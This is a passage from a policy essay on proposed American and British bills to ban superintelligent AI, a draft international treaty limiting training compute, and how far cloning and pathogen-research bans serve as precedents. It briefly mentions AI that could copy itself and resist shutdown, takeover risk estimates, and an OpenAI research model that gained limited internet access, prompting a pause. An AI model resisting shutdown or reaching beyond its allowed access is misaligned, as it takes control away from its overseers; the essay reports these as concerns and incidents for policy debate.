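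The sponsors do not seem to regard this as a mistake. They listed the abilities of current models as reasons for the bill, and wrote in their summary that the department would remove dangerous capabilities from systems as well as destroy superintelligence. A company could keep a model by removing the dangerous capability, if that were technically possible. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". That reply addresses the pause but not the breadth of the precursor ban. An explicit rule giving companies time to modify or withdraw existing models would answer the objection better.

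Schlangen's broader complaint is that the bill bans systems for what they could do, whether or not they have caused harm. Every ban on creating a technology does this. The sponsors justify theirs by the size of the danger, which Sanders compared to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and a global pandemic. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would not be "a tool that we can leverage" but an entity able to copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

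The bans also pose a more practical difficulty, because developers often discover what a model can do only by training and testing it. Gain-of-function researchers face the same problem. The British draft deals with this better than the American bill appears to, since it sets out the precautions developers must take and promises some protection for those who report accidents. But the draft also presumes a substantial risk whenever a listed skill improves. This could deter a great deal of ordinary work, because improving a model at programming tends to make it better at hacking.

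The American bill's vague wording is a further problem because the bill creates serious crimes. It uses "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it, and a judge could question whether "greatly accelerate" is clear enough, as Judge Williams did with "experiment" in Illinois.

### Support and opposition

Some supporters of the American bill work at companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement reported by Fortune that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

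The sponsors also point to the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour its promise. Some in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

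Even some people who fear superintelligence have held back from endorsing the bills. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for a verifiable agreement between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

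The main obstacle is opposition from the president and the Republican majority. The week Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Trump told the United Nations he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said whoever wins superintelligence wins. Milder alternatives have broader support. On the day Sanders announced his bill, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a plan for voluntary standards on the safe use of AI agents. Sanders still wanted candidates in the November elections to take up the subject, urging them to "start talking about it now" (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*).

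Support is less partisan in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September in favour of Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service, and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to build a coalition for a treaty. According to Sobel, more than 125 parliamentarians support the broader demand for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

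Burnham's government does not support the bill and says it is not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan called the subject one of "considerable debate and uncertainty" but accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". He relied on the AI Security Institute, a government body, to gather evidence about the risks. By October the government still could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks to address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

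### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law, and none seems close. S. 5493 has only been introduced, and S. 2938 has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025. Sanders' data centre moratorium went to the same committee in March 2026. All three will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Such bills very rarely pass, because the government controls most of Parliament's time. The Commons had scheduled the second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November, but the bill does not appear to have advanced. Australia's private bill on research cloning succeeded in 2006 only after the prime minister allowed a free vote, and Sobel has no similar opportunity yet.

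### A narrower bill on self-improvement

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller measure for the next Congress, a "skinny bill" to stop recursive self-improvement until people have better control of it. Reason reports that he called it "a really important priority" and thought it might win some Republican votes.

A ban of this kind would regulate a process, so a laboratory would not have to guess whether its next model might count as superintelligence. It would leave out the general pause and the new department, which is hard to sell to Republicans. Its supporters could present it as a rule against losing control of AI research, without asking anyone to agree on what superintelligence is.

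A ban on AI doing AI research is hard to write because AI already does part of that work. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would stop programmers from using ordinary coding assistants, and a rule against only fully automatic research might stop nothing, because companies could keep one person nominally in charge. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his September bill, whose wording on this is among its weakest parts. The British draft offers a better start, since it lists the activities that count as AI research and its test is whether a person approved each important stage. Legislators would still have to decide how much attention a person must give a stage for the approval to count.

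### A draft treaty

Both bills would commit their governments to seek an international ban, but neither includes the text of a treaty. Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a treaty text in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances until AI development could continue safely.

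The draft treaty would forbid training any new model with more than 10^24 operations, so it does not depend on recognising superintelligence. The limit is a hundredth of the threshold in S. 2938. By Epoch AI's estimates, it is a few times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 and about a twentieth of what it used for GPT-4 in 2023. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would be legal but monitored. The treaty would be stricter than the American bill on new models but more lenient on existing ones, because people could keep using many of today's AI applications.

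Governments would check compliance by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone who hid a smaller cluster could not easily break the limit. Chips would be easier to police than the equipment for biological weapons, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and large clusters need a lot of electricity.

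Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, such as work on training powerful models with far less computation. Inspectors cannot detect this research by counting chips, since a few people with a modest computer could do some of it. They would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence, which a determined government can defeat for a long time, as the Soviet Union did with its hidden weapons institutes. If researchers still found ways to train powerful models with far less computation, the limit of 10^24 operations would stop fewer dangerous models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken the agreement, and that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

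## How far the precedents apply to frontier AI models

Campaigners against superintelligence often cite human cloning as proof that societies can decide not to build something. Seven features largely determined what happened to cloning and to dangerous gain-of-function research, and frontier AI differs from both in most of them.

| Feature | Human cloning | Dangerous gain-of-function research | Frontier AI |
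|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial demand | Small | Small; mostly public grants | Very large |
| Capable actors | A few laboratories since 2013 | Dozens of funded projects | A few American companies, with Chinese ones some months behind |
| Visibility of inputs | Low: eggs and ordinary clinic equipment | Moderate: secure laboratories, which also do routine work | High for chips and data centres, low for algorithms |
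| Valued activity with the same first steps | Research cloning | Work on vaccines and drug resistance | Training of ordinary AI models |
| Substitutes | Donated eggs and sperm; reprogrammed cells for research | Partial: weakened or harmless strains | Partial: existing models and specialised tools |
| Public revulsion | Strong and lasting | Some, mostly since COVID-19 | Widespread worry, but no taboo on use |
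| Rivalry between states | Slight | Secret weapons programmes | Intense, mainly between the United States and China |

### Money and users

The clearest difference is the amount of money involved. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) gives the capital spending that four companies plan for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Not all of it is for AI. In the cloning dispute, the nearest equivalent was the $3 billion that California's voters committed to stem cell research over ten years, of which cloning was a small part. The four companies plan to spend that much about every day and a half. Clonaid, which wanted to clone babies, turned out to have two employees.

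The cloning bans cost almost nobody any existing income, but a ban broad enough to cover today's AI models would take away products that people use every week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it still made an operating loss, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*.

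The safest conclusion from the earlier cases is that a condition on government funding would barely affect AI companies. Such conditions stopped many pathogen experiments, but AI companies get their money from customers and investors.

Few companies can train a frontier model, which ought to make a pause easier, as the small size of their field did for the influenza researchers who paused their own work in 2012. But Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. If China also paused but no other country did, they expected the next competitor to take a couple of years to catch up.

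A single breach of an AI ban would also matter more than a breach of a cloning ban. A successful cloner produces one child, while a developer who trains a dangerous model produces a file that others can copy or steal. The research group AI Impacts argues in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (c. 2023) that someone who worries about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one, but one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. An AI ban that worked as well as the restrictions on nuclear power might therefore still fail.

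### What inspectors could see

A cloning laboratory can fit in a rented room, but frontier AI needs thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues report that only a few companies supply them. Nvidia designs the great majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Outsiders could not make a similar estimate for the world's cloning laboratories.

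But progress also comes from better data and algorithms, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out, and the draft treaty's limit on computation is already close to what useful models need. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computation, so a fourfold gain in efficiency would let someone legally train an equally capable model.

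Inspectors would also have to work out what the chips were doing. AI Impacts warns that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors of biological laboratories would have had a similar problem. Scher and colleagues suggest a partial solution in which inspectors could allow only slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a finished model does.

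They thought it would be harder to check that nobody was using an existing model for forbidden research. This did not worry them much in August 2025, because models then did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The problem is bigger now, since METR attributes most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research. Supporters of a ban are right that large training runs are easier to detect than cloning, but they have much less reason to say so about research that people do with existing models.

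### Worry and disgust

The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* says polls show consistent and overwhelming opposition to cloning children. Gallup has asked Americans about human cloning since 2001, and in most years more than 80 percent have called it morally wrong. Scientists also saw little use for it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Will 'common sense' keep us from making human clones?* quotes Robin Lovell-Badge, a developmental biologist in London, as saying "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it".

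Many Americans are uneasy about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

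Plenty of people who worry about AI use it anyway, whereas people who find cloning disgusting don't want a clone. Pollsters also asked about AI's speed and danger, not about sending developers to prison. Polls on cloning people were a poor guide to how senators would vote on cloned embryos, and the AI polls may be no better a guide to votes on AI. No region was excited about cloned babies, but attitudes to AI differ between regions, which matters for a treaty. In the 32 countries covered by Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

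### The argument that restraint is possible

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, cited human cloning as a precedent for AI in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that anyone able to make a million copies of a person and improve their DNA could earn a fortune, but that scientists and the public found the idea disgusting after discussing it in the 1970s, and governments eventually banned it. He suggested that the bans had worked, since people don't meet human clones on the street.

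His history needs some correction. Most of the national bans came after Dolly, and the technical difficulty alone explains why there were no human clones before 2013. Since then a few laboratories have had the skill, and as far as anyone knows none has used it to start a pregnancy. This is evidence of restraint, but only by a small group of people who had little to gain.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected a wider set of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had begun or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks people forget the weapons that were never built, and so underestimate how often technologies are abandoned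 or avoided.

The list shows that restraint is more common than most people assume, but not how likely it is, because nobody has counted the cases in which a government wanted to hold back and failed. Maas does not expect AI to be an easy case. Technologies that a country gave up unilaterally often took a long time to develop with no profitable product along the way, were controlled by a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. AI has these features weakly or not at all.

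The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence, gives a more confident answer. Its page *Can a technology really be stopped?* lists American rules on nuclear power, new drugs, housing and hair styling, and argues that the real obstacle to stopping AI is that people do not understand the threat. Most of these are licensing rules, which are good evidence that governments can slow an industry down but weak evidence that they can keep an invention from existing.

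Germany banned human cloning six years before Dolly the sheep was born, which counters the objection that a ban on superintelligence is premature. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes that objection in its subtitle, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." In January 2026 Lord Hunt, who as a health minister had taken Britain's 2001 cloning ban through the House of Lords, asked the government to seek an international moratorium on superintelligence. He cited the inquiry behind Britain's 1990 embryo law (Hansard, 2026). Its chair, Mary Warnock, proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days.

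That limit was easy to accept because no laboratory was near it. A ban on a distant superintelligence would be easy to accept for the same reason, but bans on its precursors would not, since today's models already have some of the forbidden traits. Legislators who act early also risk defining the technology wrongly, as the British did when they defined an embryo by fertilisation.

### The argument that cloning was easy to give up

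Some people who want AI development to stop have strong doubts about the precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, which also produced the draft treaty, concedes that there are "no perfect historical analogies" for a global halt. Earlier bans mostly dealt with technologies of modest short-term benefit, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful to businesses and armies well before development has to stop. The paper cites the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as partial examples. Neither is very close, since armies had little use for germs and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals.

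AI Impacts looked for harder cases, in which people held back from something valuable. It chose geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In each, social norms and regulation held up a technology worth billions of dollars or more. Safety rules, for example, raised the cost of building American nuclear plants about tenfold. AI Impacts acknowledges that these cases are limited as precedents because the benefits would mostly have gone to the public, so no company had a strong reason to fight the restrictions. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make. AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion when it wrote, a fraction of what four companies plan to spend this year.

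Tegmark debated the question with Dean Ball in *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, mainly objected that any legal definition would cover systems people want. He described an AI that had largely solved mathematics, wrote better code than any human and sped up AI research. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and wouldn't endanger anyone. Sanders' bill would ban it, because greatly accelerating AI research is one of the six traits the bill forbids.

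Ball also thought that nobody could find out whether superintelligence was safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do so, and he considered such a monopoly dangerous in itself. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a system was safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. This avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, but it replaces the ban with a licence.

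Tegmark then called building automated AI researchers "digital gain of function research", and asked why biologists needed approval and special laboratories when AI companies faced no binding rules. Ball answered that it is "very, very hard to just purely regulate bits", and preferred to control physical bottlenecks, such as secure laboratories and the companies that make DNA to order. This principle supports Tegmark's position more than Ball acknowledged, because advanced chips are a physical bottleneck too. But limiting chips stops people from making an AI model, while screening DNA orders stops only a dangerous use of one.

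The disagreement over a ban rested on a disagreement about the danger. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90 percent if governments did nothing. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that killed large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent, and later said he had made the number up on the spot. No precedent can settle that difference. Someone who shares Tegmark's estimate will want to attempt a ban even if it is unlikely to work, while someone who shares Ball's will think the danger too small to justify one.

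They also disagreed about foreign rivals. Tegmark distinguishes the race for economic and military strength, which countries can win with AI they control, from a race to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He doubts that China's Communist Party would let a company build something that could overthrow it. The head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, similarly argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state gains from a technology that no one can control.

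His argument works only for governments that believe control is impossible. A government that expects its own engineers to keep control will see a military advantage to be gained, and the United States has a lead to protect. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up that lead. In the Lords debate, the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones called a moratorium highly desirable but did not think it possible in the short term with Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, thought one would be unenforceable. The United Nations failed to agree on a cloning treaty even without military rivalry, so this precedent is discouraging for AI.

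### Macintosh on cloning and gene editing

Kerry Lynn Macintosh, a law professor at Santa Clara University, asked in 2024 why reproductive cloning had attracted bans in the United States while heritable gene editing had met less opposition. She gave three reasons. Cloning is asexual reproduction, which made it seem unnatural. People wrongly thought it copied a person. It also became tied to research in which scientists made cloned embryos and destroyed them for stem cells. Gene editing, by contrast, still involves an egg and a sperm, and scientists had learned to make and edit stem cells without embryos.

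The annual rider that keeps the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of gene editing also made a ban on it less necessary. Macintosh predicts that legislators would still not ban the treatment if Congress relaxed the rider for serious inherited diseases. She thinks they might keep the rider for genetic enhancement to avoid the argument.

The first two reasons apply only loosely to AI, because training a model is not a way of having children. Still, some opponents object in similar terms. Tegmark calls superintelligence a new species, and says that many faith leaders signed the 2025 statement because they saw a threat to human dignity. If Macintosh is right, such language should win more support for a ban than technical arguments about computing power, but so far this is a guess.

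Her third reason is easier to test. It implies that a technology attracts bans when people connect it with something that already has determined opponents. For AI, the best candidate is the data centre. On 3 November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. This fits the theory, but these voters mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution. A law that banned superintelligence while leaving the data centres open would not satisfy them, just as a narrow cloning ban did not satisfy opponents of embryo research.

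Macintosh's point about the rider suggests that legislators do not pass a ban when a less visible obstacle already prevents the activity. American AI developers do not need a licence, so Congress cannot stop them by telling an agency to withhold one. However, *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how governments might halt AI systems, reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, under protest, at the government's request. If such requests keep working, Congress will have one more reason not to legislate.

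Macintosh's theory rests on two technologies, both in human reproduction, and she knew how each case had turned out when she chose her factors. She predicts fierce opposition to pronuclear transfer, a form of mitochondrial replacement that destroys two fertilised eggs to make one. Britain already allows it, so her prediction can hold only in countries where political parties disagree over how to treat embryos. Her theory is useful for AI mainly as a source of hypotheses.

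### What the pauses suggest

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. In August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

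OpenAI's second pause resembles the Cambridge moratorium on recombinant DNA, which also ended when the people in charge adopted new precautions. Like the 2014 federal pause on virus research, it followed a safety failure. But it lasted 11 days, while the federal pause lasted 38 months. OpenAI knew which fault it had to fix and could decide alone when it was satisfied. Its pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly and resume, but it is very weak evidence that a company would stop for a year or that an industry-wide pause would be brief.

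Several leaders of AI companies have said they would accept more restrictions if others did the same. Lord Hunt told the Lords that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. According to *The Law of Stop*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed coordinated checkpoints on capability and evaluators placed inside the companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed this the same day. The influenza researchers of 2012 went further and stopped their work, though they had no Chinese competitors outside the agreement.

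*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s as proof that a pause need not sacrifice progress. Scientists agreed on levels of containment at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. This reading is fair, but the biologists could test their precautions within months, whereas Scher and colleagues think a halt on AI might have to last decades because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

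A long moratorium on a technology may lead countries to ban it or postpone it indefinitely, and may discourage the basic research that could make it safe. *Heritable Genome Editing and the Downsides of a Global Moratorium* (Macintosh, 2019) raised both concerns about a worldwide pause on gene-edited babies. AI Impacts found an example of the second effect in geoengineering, where opponents cite the lack of evidence on safety and also oppose the small experiments that would supply it.

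The pathogen pauses of 2012, 2014 and 2025 support her first fear, since all three ran far past their planned length. This is only three cases, but an AI moratorium that ended only on scientific consensus would have an even less definite end, which people who fear superintelligence may welcome.

Delay would also affect AI differently than it affected cloning. While Congress argued about cloning, researchers switched to reprogrammed cells, and the pressure to clone embryos fell. During a pause that covered only large training runs, chips would keep improving and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with less computation. The first company to resume could then build a much stronger model than the one it had postponed.
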